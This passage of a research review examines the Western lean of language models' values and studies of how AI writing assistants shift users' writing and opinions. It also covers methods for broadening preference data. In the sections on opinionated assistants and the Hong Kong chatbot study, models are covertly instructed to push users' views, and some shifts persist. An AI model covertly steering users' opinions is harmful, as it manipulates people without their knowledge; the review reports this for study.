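| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

Translation barely changed the match or made it worse. The other figures look small partly because each model gave one answer per question, and one answer can't match a divided population. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, even the best single answer leaves a gap of 40%. So the models may contain more information about these countries than the table suggests.

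*The Culture Within* (2026) provides some evidence that models' internal representations of countries reflect differences in their people's values. It compared how models represent 43 countries internally with how people there answer the World Values Survey. Countries that a model represents as similar tended to have similar survey answers, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance alone. Asking for a prediction seems to draw on a model's information about a country better than asking for an opinion does, at least for three of Wedgwood and colleagues' four models.

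The language of the prompt has more effect when the task is to simulate local people. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which covers eight models and 27 countries, reports that prompts in the local language generally made simulations more accurate, though unevenly. But changing the language can alter a model's judgements without bringing them closer to local values. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' verdicts on moral dilemmas with the values of native speakers of each language and found few consistent links.

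These results suggest that asking the questions in English probably doesn't cause most of the lean. They also suggest that a user in Cairo who writes in Arabic won't reliably get answers closer to those of other Egyptians.

### Chinese and American models

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the influence of developers' nationality by comparing ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from the two countries. The researchers used a 36-item moral questionnaire and 19 questions on whether acts such as divorce are ever justifiable. They adjusted for each respondent's average rating to remove any general preference for high numbers. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, although the Chinese government requires the country's models to reflect socialist values.

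On the questions about justifiable acts, Chinese models leaned towards Americans only about a tenth less than other models did. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was from China also reduced the lean only slightly. The moral questionnaire results call for some caution, because the average Chinese answers were themselves slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. But the gap was much larger for every model.

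Smaller studies disagree. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored two Chinese and two American models on the Hofstede dimensions, each in its own country's language, and concluded that each pair reflected its own country's values. However, DeepSeek, one of the Chinese models, scored highest of the four on indulgence, contrary to what China's Hofstede scores predict. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested an American, a Polish and a Chinese model, and none did best on its home country. The Chinese model did worst on Chinese respondents, but it was about a third the size of the others, and the result rests on a single survey question. Haslett and colleagues' much larger comparison seems the best guide, although their models date from 2025 or earlier.

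Neither the language of the questions nor the developer's nationality seems to matter much, which is consistent with Western training text being the cause but doesn't establish it. Chinese developers also train on a great deal of English text, and their models show the same lean. This separates the influence of the company from that of the text, but the lean could still come from something else the companies share.

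Nguyen and Ahmad argue that their results count against the training-text explanation, because the Chinese Qwen models remained on the self-expression side and AceGPT did not move towards Arab countries. This evidence is weak, because the Qwen models' answers may reflect English training text, and AceGPT refused too many questions to have a position.

Chinese companies may also have trained on the output of American models. Haslett and colleagues mention both OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek did this and reports that DeepSeek's model sometimes identifies itself as GPT-4. Training on another model's output can pass on its stances, as WildChat passed on GPT-3.5's neutrality. This could explain why the models are alike, but not why the model they learned from leaned towards the West.

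Fine-tuning choices may better explain why models' answers lean American. Developers everywhere train assistants to avoid harm, and on the moral questionnaire both models and Americans put more weight on care for others than Chinese respondents did. When Haslett and colleagues left out the items about care, the gap between the two nationalities shrank by about a third. In the other survey, leaving out the question about homosexuality reduced the gap by a tenth, more than leaving out any other question did. Haslett and colleagues speculate that harmlessness training could account for part of the lean, but Durmus and colleagues found that varying the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions their model matched.

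"Western" may be the wrong description of these models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people on ten basic values, such as security and achievement. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Some of this distance may come from the method, because the models answered in 625 specially designed scenarios and the people took an ordinary survey. Even so, every model has a closest country, however little it resembles the people there. A model that developers have trained to be kind, tolerant and open-minded might come out closest to Sweden or Finland without having learned its answers from Swedes or Finns.

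### Advice, stories and everyday choices

Few people ask an assistant survey questions, such as how they would rate abortion from 1 to 10, and a model's answers to them may not predict its other behaviour. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment with open models in which questionnaire answers were almost unrelated to free-text responses to concrete situations (median correlation 0.04). Several researchers have therefore tested models on more ordinary tasks. The Meta survey's finding that models matched only 41% of people's preferences comes from one such test, which used everyday prompts.

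*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 gave on ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a parent's wishes about a career. The prompts presented the user as being from one of ten countries, and some were in the user's own language. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with local answers to related survey questions. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria.

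The average is less reliable than it looks, because a score for advice about an arranged marriage and a country's average opinion of divorce are not on the same scale, even if both run from 1 to 5, and the two judge models agreed only moderately. Japan was the one country where the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japanese people. But Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries, so advice that was much the same for everyone could fall below that score without any stereotyping.

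Comparisons within the study don't depend on matching the two scales. When the prompt named the user's country, writing in the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, and made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) tested 600 questions about personal relationships in twelve languages. It likewise found that asking a model to play a person from a culture changes its style of advice differently from asking in that culture's language.

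Didenko and colleagues wrote a test of 224 short scenarios with the help of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each scenario has two reasonable options, one of them more secular or more favourable to personal freedom. In September 2026 they reported results for twenty models, including several Russian ones. The table shows the share of scenarios in which some of these models picked the second option, averaged over four roles, such as adviser and judge of someone else's behaviour. The second option was the more secular or freer one in about nine out of ten of the scenarios that the researchers could classify.

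| Model | Developer's country | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 84% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | France | 78% |
| YandexGPT | Russia | 67% |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 64% |
| GPT-5 | United States | 58% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 57% |

American models have both the highest and lowest scores, with the Russian and Chinese models between them. Since the options always appeared in the same order, a model with a slight preference for second options would look freer than it is. Nobody gave the scenarios to people, so the scores can't show whether 84% is high by Swedish or any other standards. The models' ranking was fairly stable across roles, subjects, and English and Russian versions, but the average score was 57% when models acted for a user and 80% when they judged other people's behaviour.

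Tests of models' writing have produced mixed results. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) asked models for metaphors about ideas such as time, death and freedom, with and without naming a culture. For time, the metaphors written without a named culture were closer to the American ones than to the Indian or Brazilian ones, but for success and freedom they were sometimes closer to another country's. Nguyen and Ahmad cite a clearer result from a 2024 study by Naous and colleagues, who swapped Arab and Western names and foods in Arabic text and found that models favoured the Western ones, even models trained specifically for Arabic.

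The language of a prompt can also affect practical judgements. According to *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), two models expressed more stigma about mental illness when prompted in Chinese than in English. They also missed more stigmatising statements and rated people's problems as less severe. This may reflect attitudes in Chinese text. Whatever the cause, a clinic that used such a model would get worse screening in Chinese.

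The newest models in these tests include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developers have since released successors that may score differently. For the models tested so far, results from questionnaires and everyday tasks agree most closely on private life. In Haslett and colleagues' survey, questions about homosexuality and casual sex were among those on which models differed most from Chinese respondents. Jeripity Venkata found that models gave the most individualist advice on women's careers after marriage and on arranged marriages. The models Didenko and colleagues tested favoured the secular or freer option most often in scenarios about family.

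The pattern weakens or reverses in scenarios about work. The models Didenko and colleagues tested chose the freer option in 58% of work scenarios, compared with 76% of family ones. When a user wanted to challenge a manager, the three models Jeripity Venkata tested advised more deference than local survey answers would suggest. A model will therefore probably look more Western on a questionnaire with many items about sex, marriage and religion than on one about bosses and employees.

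## Experiments on people who write and decide with AI

A model's tilt towards certain values would matter less if it didn't influence users. Researchers have tested this influence mainly by comparing people asked to write with an AI assistant with people who write alone. They have looked for changes in style, in stated opinions and, much less often, in values after people stop using the assistant. Assistants clearly change style and can shift stated opinions within minutes, but there is very little evidence on lasting effects on values.

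### Pizza, Christmas and Diwali

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans on Prolific. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 of them saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key. Although the researchers did not tell the model to favour any culture, the first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

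To measure how alike the texts were, the researchers converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They compared every Indian text with every American text on the same subject. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. Texts by people from the same country also became more alike, but by less.

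Both groups could have contributed to this convergence, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared texts where only one group had used suggestions. With suggestions, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, while Americans' writing moved 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. Some of this difference may arise because Indians used the assistant more: about 53% of their text came from suggestions, compared with 42% for Americans. The statistical tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them, so the results are less certain than the paper implies.

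Another test avoids this problem. A program trained to tell Indian from American texts was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI suggestions and 83.5% of the time when they wrote with them. For the leave emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Since Indians wrote 36 of the 65 assisted emails, a program that always answered "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. Leave emails rarely mention food or festivals, so the assistant probably changed people's phrasing as well as their subject matter.

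Differences in the topics people chose were small enough to be chance. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose Christmas, compared with five of the 36 who had them. The descriptions differed more noticeably. One person writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while one with suggestions wrote about family gatherings, gifts and warmth.

The paper's abstract reports greater efficiency gains for Americans, meaning that they gained more speed from each suggestion they accepted. Suggestions cut the average time per text by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that could be due to chance. But Indians let the assistant write more of the text.

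### Emails to a boss

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that offered a complete draft instead of a few words. The study analysed emails from 86 Japanese and 89 American employees, who wrote to a supervisor in their own language to ask a favour, disagree or refuse a task. Each person wrote one email alone, one with a direct draft and one with an indirect, apologetic draft. The researchers counted apologies, hedges and other markers of indirectness or politeness per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese emails had significantly more of these markers than the American emails.

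| Writers | Draft | Change in markers per 100 words | Share of final email from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Direct | −3.70 | 87% |
| Japanese | Indirect | +0.23 | 90% |
| American | Direct | −0.53 | 95% |
| American | Indirect | +4.90 | 94% |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. This is almost inevitable when people keep about nine tenths of a draft, because they end up with its style, and those whose own style was furthest from it change the most. The study's statistical model also shows that the writers' own styles almost disappeared, whichever country they came from. If one person's unaided email scored a point higher than another's, their assisted emails differed by only about 0.07 points.

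The experiment exaggerates what a Japanese user would normally experience, because the researchers picked drafts that contrasted strongly. When they prompted GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Japanese, all three wrote more indirect drafts than in English. A model's tone therefore seems to adapt to the language of the prompt more readily than its answers to values surveys do.

A change of style can also affect what readers believe about the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of these versions and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the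 time.

Some 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted writers 7.8 points out of 100 more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. They were also more likely to think these writers had high incomes and were native English speakers. On 22 of 29 measures, the assisted writers seemed more alike than they did in their own words. The three models, one of them Chinese, generally changed readers' impressions in the same direction, so switching between them would have restored little of the variety.

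### Assistants with a built-in opinion

An AI assistant can influence what someone writes without changing what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested for both effects by asking 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that it is good or that it is bad.

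Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in a given sentence. The opinions in their posts differed from the control group's by about half a standard deviation. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Surveyed opinion differed from the control group's by 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the differences in writing. If opinions followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.2 would mean that a random assisted participant was closer to the assistant's view than a random control participant about 56% of the time.

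Jakesch and colleagues tested only one topic, on which few people have firm views, and didn't survey participants' opinions before the writing task. A later study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, addressed both problems. In its first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those given biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Reading a list of the assistant's arguments before writing had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had surveyed their opinions weeks earlier. People given biased suggestions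 moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not.

About 30% of the assisted participants in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, yet as a group their opinions also shifted. Roughly three quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The study is good evidence that the effect is real, but it is not an independent replication, because four of its six authors had also worked on the 2023 experiment.

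The nature of the shift is less clear. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or have the assistant's arguments fresh in mind. In the last case, the effect could fade within hours.

These assistants were also far more one-sided than ordinary assistants. In the 2023 study, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side. A model that leans slightly secular by default would probably have a weaker effect per session, but people may use it every day.

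### Warnings and resistance

Two studies found no reliable benefit from telling people about an AI's bias, which should help if they shift because they fail to notice it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards, but neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift. Röttger and colleagues showed a new group of writers notices about AI's tendencies, such as making political opinions seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often the writers edited the AI's paragraphs or preferred them to their own.

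Most writers in the British study said they didn't want AI to make their opinions look more extreme, yet they usually chose paragraphs that did. A model trained on those choices would learn to write in a way that the same people say they don't want. Röttger and colleagues also used reward models trained on readers' judgements to pick paragraphs that better preserved the writer's position. This reduced the distortion, but writers liked the results less.

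A notice about the AI's values did reduce how much people relied on it. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, repeated some of the Indian and American writing tasks with 149 people. Before writing, some of them saw a bar chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions about religion, trust and other values. Seeing the chart reduced the share of text that came from the AI by an average of 20%. It also made the texts more distinctive, except when the chart included the participant's own values for comparison.

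Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so people probably became warier of the assistant in general rather than correcting for a particular bias. Gao and colleagues measured how much AI text people used, not what they believed afterwards. Their result is therefore compatible with the failed warnings, especially because people who accept no suggestions can still change their opinions.

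Some people resist by not using the assistant. In the email experiment, 97% of Japanese participants asked for a draft both times, compared with 64% of Americans. Some Americans said they wanted to express what they really felt or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. The main analysis included only participants who asked for both drafts, so its results describe willing users. In the social media study, about a quarter of the participants with an assistant accepted no suggestions, and people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer.

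*Reactive Writers* (2026) interviewed people who had written with an opinionated assistant and found that they generally felt in control even when they accepted its suggestions. A few had a worse experience because the assistant didn't share their views or style. Users whose values are far from a model's may therefore be more likely to notice its bias, although people tend to be poor judges of whether the model has influenced them.

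### Two weeks later

The closest evidence on lasting values comes from Hong Kong. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people, mostly students, rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. After rating each act, participants talked in Chinese for five minutes with a chatbot based on ByteDance's Doubao model. The chatbot had instructions to change their judgement of four of the acts. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

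The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5, argued for strictness when it was below 5, and picked a direction at random when it was exactly 5. Among the 47 people who completed the follow-up, ratings in the lenient condition fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and were 6.81 about two weeks later. In the strict condition, which had only 26 people, they rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Ratings after neutral conversations didn't change significantly. The effect on how much punishment people recommended was small and inconsistent.

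Anyone whose first rating was above or below 5 was therefore pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings also tend to drift that way when people repeat them. The average for the neutral conversations can't reveal this drift because it mixes high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation. They also write that the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

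Even if the shift is entirely real, it concerns people's judgements of the few acts they had discussed. Someone who becomes more forgiving of one manager may not have changed their view of family loyalty. The study also had no human persuaders for comparison, so a persuasive friend might have had the same effect.

None of these experiments measured whether a model's ordinary cultural tilt changes its users' values. The assistants in the opinion studies and the chatbot in Hong Kong were told to take a side. Agarwal and colleagues used a model without such instructions and gave participants a values questionnaire after the writing tasks, but they report only how Indians differed from Americans, not how participants who received suggestions differed from those who didn't.

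The experiments also didn't follow anyone through months of normal use, or observe whether an assistant's advice changed what people did about a marriage, a job or a parent. Participants lived in the United States, Britain, India, Japan and Hong Kong, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about users in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. Economists could study television's slow effect on family size because the signal reached different towns in different years. Researchers would need a similar comparison to study the slow effects of AI assistants, and people who have never used one will become harder to find.

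## Trials of broader preference data

Researchers have tried to broaden the data without waiting for evidence on long-term effects. They have changed who supplies the preferences, how much each rating counts, how training treats disagreement, and who writes the rules for a model's behaviour. Most trials report an improvement, but its size depends a good deal on the judge, which is often another language model.

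### Turning survey answers into comparisons

Recruiting matched samples of raters in dozens of countries would be expensive, but survey organisations have already interviewed such samples about their values. *PLURAL* (July 2026), from a team at Cornell University, uses the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. The team kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live, such as which qualities children should learn, and dropped 18 about other matters, such as whether elections are fair or how often the respondent attends religious services. The first release covers 20 countries, with 100 respondents from each, matched to that country's population on sex, age and education.

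Language models turn the survey answers into comparisons in two stages. In the first, a model receives one respondent's personal details and their answers to one group of questions. It writes five situations in which such a person might ask for advice, each with a short reply that fits the answers and another that goes against them. In the second, a model expands both replies to the length and tone of a normal assistant reply without changing their stance. For example, a model used the answers of a Brazilian woman in her fifties to write a question about joining an unofficial strike at a factory where there had been two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises her to report the danger through official channels, while the rejected one encourages her to fight for her safety.

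Each respondent's survey answers were used to generate up to 205 comparisons, which the respondent never saw. Because a model wrote everything except the survey answers, the data might contain the model's stereotypes of Brazilians, for example, instead of Brazilians' views. The team read 50 examples and judged 98% of them faithful to the respondent's answers, although some had odd details, such as a cannabis shop in Japan. Using only the synthetic replies, a program could identify which of five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time, compared with 89% using the survey answers. This second check does little to rule out stereotyping, because stereotyped replies would also make countries easy to tell apart.

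A more informative comparison uses PersonaHub, a collection of invented character sketches. The team ran the same two stages on about 1,300 sketches that mention India. With about 5,000 comparisons from each source, the survey-based data reduced a trained model's error by 18.1% and the sketches reduced it by 7.0%. Real answers therefore seem to add information that a model doesn't supply from a sketch. A stricter test would keep the same respondents but shuffle their answers. Even with real answers, models still choose the two opposing positions in each comparison and write them all in English.

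### Five country models

To test whether a model could learn from these data, the team used DPO to train separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The copies then answered 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of middle managers in 62 societies that describes cultures on nine dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7, and the team compared each copy's averages with its country's. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3%. The Brazilian copy did no worse than the original on a general knowledge test. Two Qwen models trained on the Brazilian data improved by only 6 to 7%. GPT-5 Mini had also helped write the training examples, but stronger judge models gave very similar scores.

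Much of this improvement may not be specific to any country. The five copies differed from one another by an average of 0.089 points, while the countries themselves differed by 0.494. Training on Indian data cut the error for India by 0.361, from 1.304 to 0.943. If a copy trained on Japanese or Zimbabwean data differed from the Indian copy by 0.089, its error for India would be at most 1.032, so it would keep at least three quarters of that gain. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from a shift, shared by all five copies, away from Llama's defaults. SFT preserved 30% of the variation between countries, and DPO preserved 18%.

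The team also ran a blind evaluation with 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan. Each person saw ten dilemmas, each with two replies, and chose the reply "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. They favoured the country-trained copy over the original model with a probability of 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazil result could be due to chance. Against a copy of Llama trained on Community Alignment, the figures were 62% in India and 52% in Brazil.

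These people judged the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the contrast would be weaker in ordinary use. In India and Brazil, about three quarters of the participants were men, and more than half were under 30. People also do not necessarily want what is typical of their country. One Japanese participant wrote that society there values harmony, but they cared more about individual expression. A reply that matches people's beliefs about their compatriots can win this test even if few of them would choose it for themselves.

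### Giving some ratings more weight

Most of a country's ratings reflect preferences that people elsewhere share, such as a liking for clear answers. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, tried to concentrate training on the rest. They used PRISM's ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada to train a reward model for each country. Their method, SCPO, starts with a "global" reward model trained on broad data and discards every comparison where that model already agrees with the rater. It then weights each remaining comparison by

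min(1, exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected))/β)),

where r is the global model's score and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β at 1, a choice gets a weight of 0.61 if the global model scores the rejected answer half a point higher, but only 0.05 if it scores that answer three points higher. Oh and colleagues reason that a mild disagreement is more likely to be a subtle cultural preference, and a strong one a mistake or an extreme view.

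The table shows how often the reward models correctly predicted the choices of people whose ratings they had not trained on, averaged over the seven countries. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training on a country's ratings | OpenAssistant reward model | Tülu 3 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| All comparisons, weighted | 61.1% | 63.0% |
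| Disagreements only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Disagreements only, weighted (full SCPO) | 62.7% | 61.4% |

Full SCPO barely improves on ordinary training with the older OpenAssistant model and does worse than ordinary training with the newer Tülu 3. Better settings raised its score with OpenAssistant to 63.4%. Its main advantage is that it needs only about a third to a half of the comparisons. The largest gain over ordinary training, nearly 7 points, was in Mexico. Oh and colleagues reserved 15% of each country's participants for testing and included countries with as few as 21 participants, so a country's result could depend on three or four people.

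Training on disagreements alone did worse than guessing, because the model learns to contradict the global model even where the country agrees with it. It probably also learns from raters' mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues found that PRISM's participants were not always consistent, and mistakes are likely to be overrepresented among choices that contradict a good predictor. Weighting reduces the influence of these mistakes, but also that of the preferences furthest from the global model's. If Chilean raters consistently preferred a prayer where the global model strongly favoured a secular condolence, SCPO would treat their choices almost as errors. With weighting alone, the OpenAssistant reward models predicted only 18% of the choices on which raters and the global model disagreed, compared with 27% after ordinary training.

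Oh and colleagues warn against treating disagreement with a global model as authentic culture, a definition they chose because it is easy to measure. They also point out that all their data are in English, although most people in Chile and Mexico speak Spanish, and that treating a country as one culture can hide its minorities.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tried to make a single reward model fairer to different groups. They had language models answer controversial questions as members of various groups would, and found that non-religious answers got higher average scores than those of any religious group. They then trained two reward models to give pairs of these answers similar scores. The average gap between the groups whose choices a reward model predicted best and worst fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other,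 but the models' performance on general tests of reward models fell by about 8%. The method is crude, since a reward model could satisfy it by giving every answer the same score, which would make it useless for telling good answers from bad. And because language models wrote the groups' answers, the training may partly have equalised scores for stereotypes rather than for the groups' real views.

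### Changing the raters and keeping their disagreements

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether the choice of raters changes a model. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts, many of them from safety tests. The answers came from a model without safety training, so some were offensive. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

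Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings showed about 5 points more emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings showed about 5 points more than those trained on Black participants'. These effects are modest, but they come from real people's ratings rather than a simulated rater. The experiment did not train separate models on American and German ratings, so it doesn't show the effect of nationality.

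GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models, which makes it hard to say that one group's ratings were better. Men in the study rated the same answers as less toxic than women did, so a model trained on men's ratings will score worse with any judge whose standard is closer to the women's. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that agreement does not show which group's standard a model should follow.

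Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement, which occurred on about 85% of answers. The table shows how much toxicity fell compared with the untrained models, on the study's scoring scale.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority choice | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

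They conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The first conclusion seems right, but the table is weak evidence for the second. Averaging also hides minorities, since two raters who score an answer 1 and 5 have the same average as two who both score it 3, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The benefit may therefore come from recording how strongly people feel, which is also consistent with the finding that a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22% more than a two-point scale. Requiring full agreement left only about 15% of the answers, so that method had much less training data.

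### Asking the public to write the rules

Companies can also ask the public to help write the rules that a model follows. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, recruited about 1,000 adults from a single country, the United States, roughly matched to its population on age, gender, income and geography. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants could vote on proposed rules for a chatbot or add their own. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting constitution, which partly overlapped with the company's own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that this model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed no worse on other tasks.

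Two years later, OpenAI recruited more widely. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All participants could read English. They ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, in their own language if they wished. Three of the four replies represented different opinions about the best answer, so the replies did not all take the same stance.

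OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Spec, and people agreed with those rankings about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the Spec. Disagreements were most common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

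Researchers and reasoning models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's staff decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company clarified its guidance on political content for a broad audience. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt, political content tailored to particular people or groups and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI argued that participants had judged single conversations and could not see wider risks, such as large-scale manipulation. This is a reasonable objection to tailored propaganda, but it also means that the public was only advising the company. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants, and it acknowledges that such a process may not provide enough legitimacy.

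In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published more of the disagreement from the same study. Participants had also rated criteria for what a good reply should do or avoid, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The full dataset keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, many of which conflict, while a shorter "core" version keeps up to four that are popular and compatible. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted only the advantages, without moral or religious commentary. Others wanted the reply to discuss harm to women or explain the Islamic context. The core version includes criteria for a neutral tone, evidence for the advantages and a mention of gender equality, but leaves out the religious context.

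Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants. In a follow-up with 982 people, however, the two versions performed almost identically. With each version, a given person preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time. A developer who looked only at this average would see no disadvantage in dropping the minority's criteria.

### One default, local defaults or several views

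Even with better data, developers still have to choose whether the finished model should have one default for everyone, adapt to each group, or present several views. Following earlier work, Oh and colleagues call a model steerable if it can take a particular group's perspective, Overton-pluralistic if it presents a range of perspectives, and distributional if it represents how common each perspective is.

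Suppose two countries have equal numbers of users. In country A, 80% of users would like a religious condolence, and in country B, 30% would. The table shows how many people get the reply they want.

| Default reply | Country A | Country B | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular everywhere | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| Religious everywhere | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Majority's choice in each country | 80% | 70% | 75% |

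Local defaults serve many more people than either global default. But replacing the foreign secular default with a national one leaves the secular fifth of country A worse off, because they all got the reply they wanted before and now get it only if they ask.

The loss is more serious when the local norm limits what a minority, or women in general, may do. *PLURAL* reproduces respondents' values without correcting them, so if a respondent believes that men have more right to a job than women, the preferred replies argue for that position. A woman who asks about returning to work could then get her neighbours' opinion of working women as advice. *PLURAL*'s country models hardly changed on gender equality, perhaps because Llama's earlier safety training limited the change, and the paper leaves open whether a closer match to respondents' values would be faithful representation or harmful bias.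 Dierking and colleagues' experiment with one-sided training suggests that a user who disagrees with the local default may also find it hard to move the model away from it.

Stereotyping is a risk even when the local norm is harmless. An assistant that infers religion or family values from a user's country will be wrong about many individuals, and may be badly wrong about migrants. A model that ignores the country avoids this mistake but usually keeps its Western lean. What users say about themselves is a better guide than their country, and relying on it also protects local minorities. But any model that adapts well to a group's values can also persuade that group more effectively. Oh and colleagues warn of regionally tailored misinformation, a risk similar to the one that made OpenAI cautious about tailored political content.

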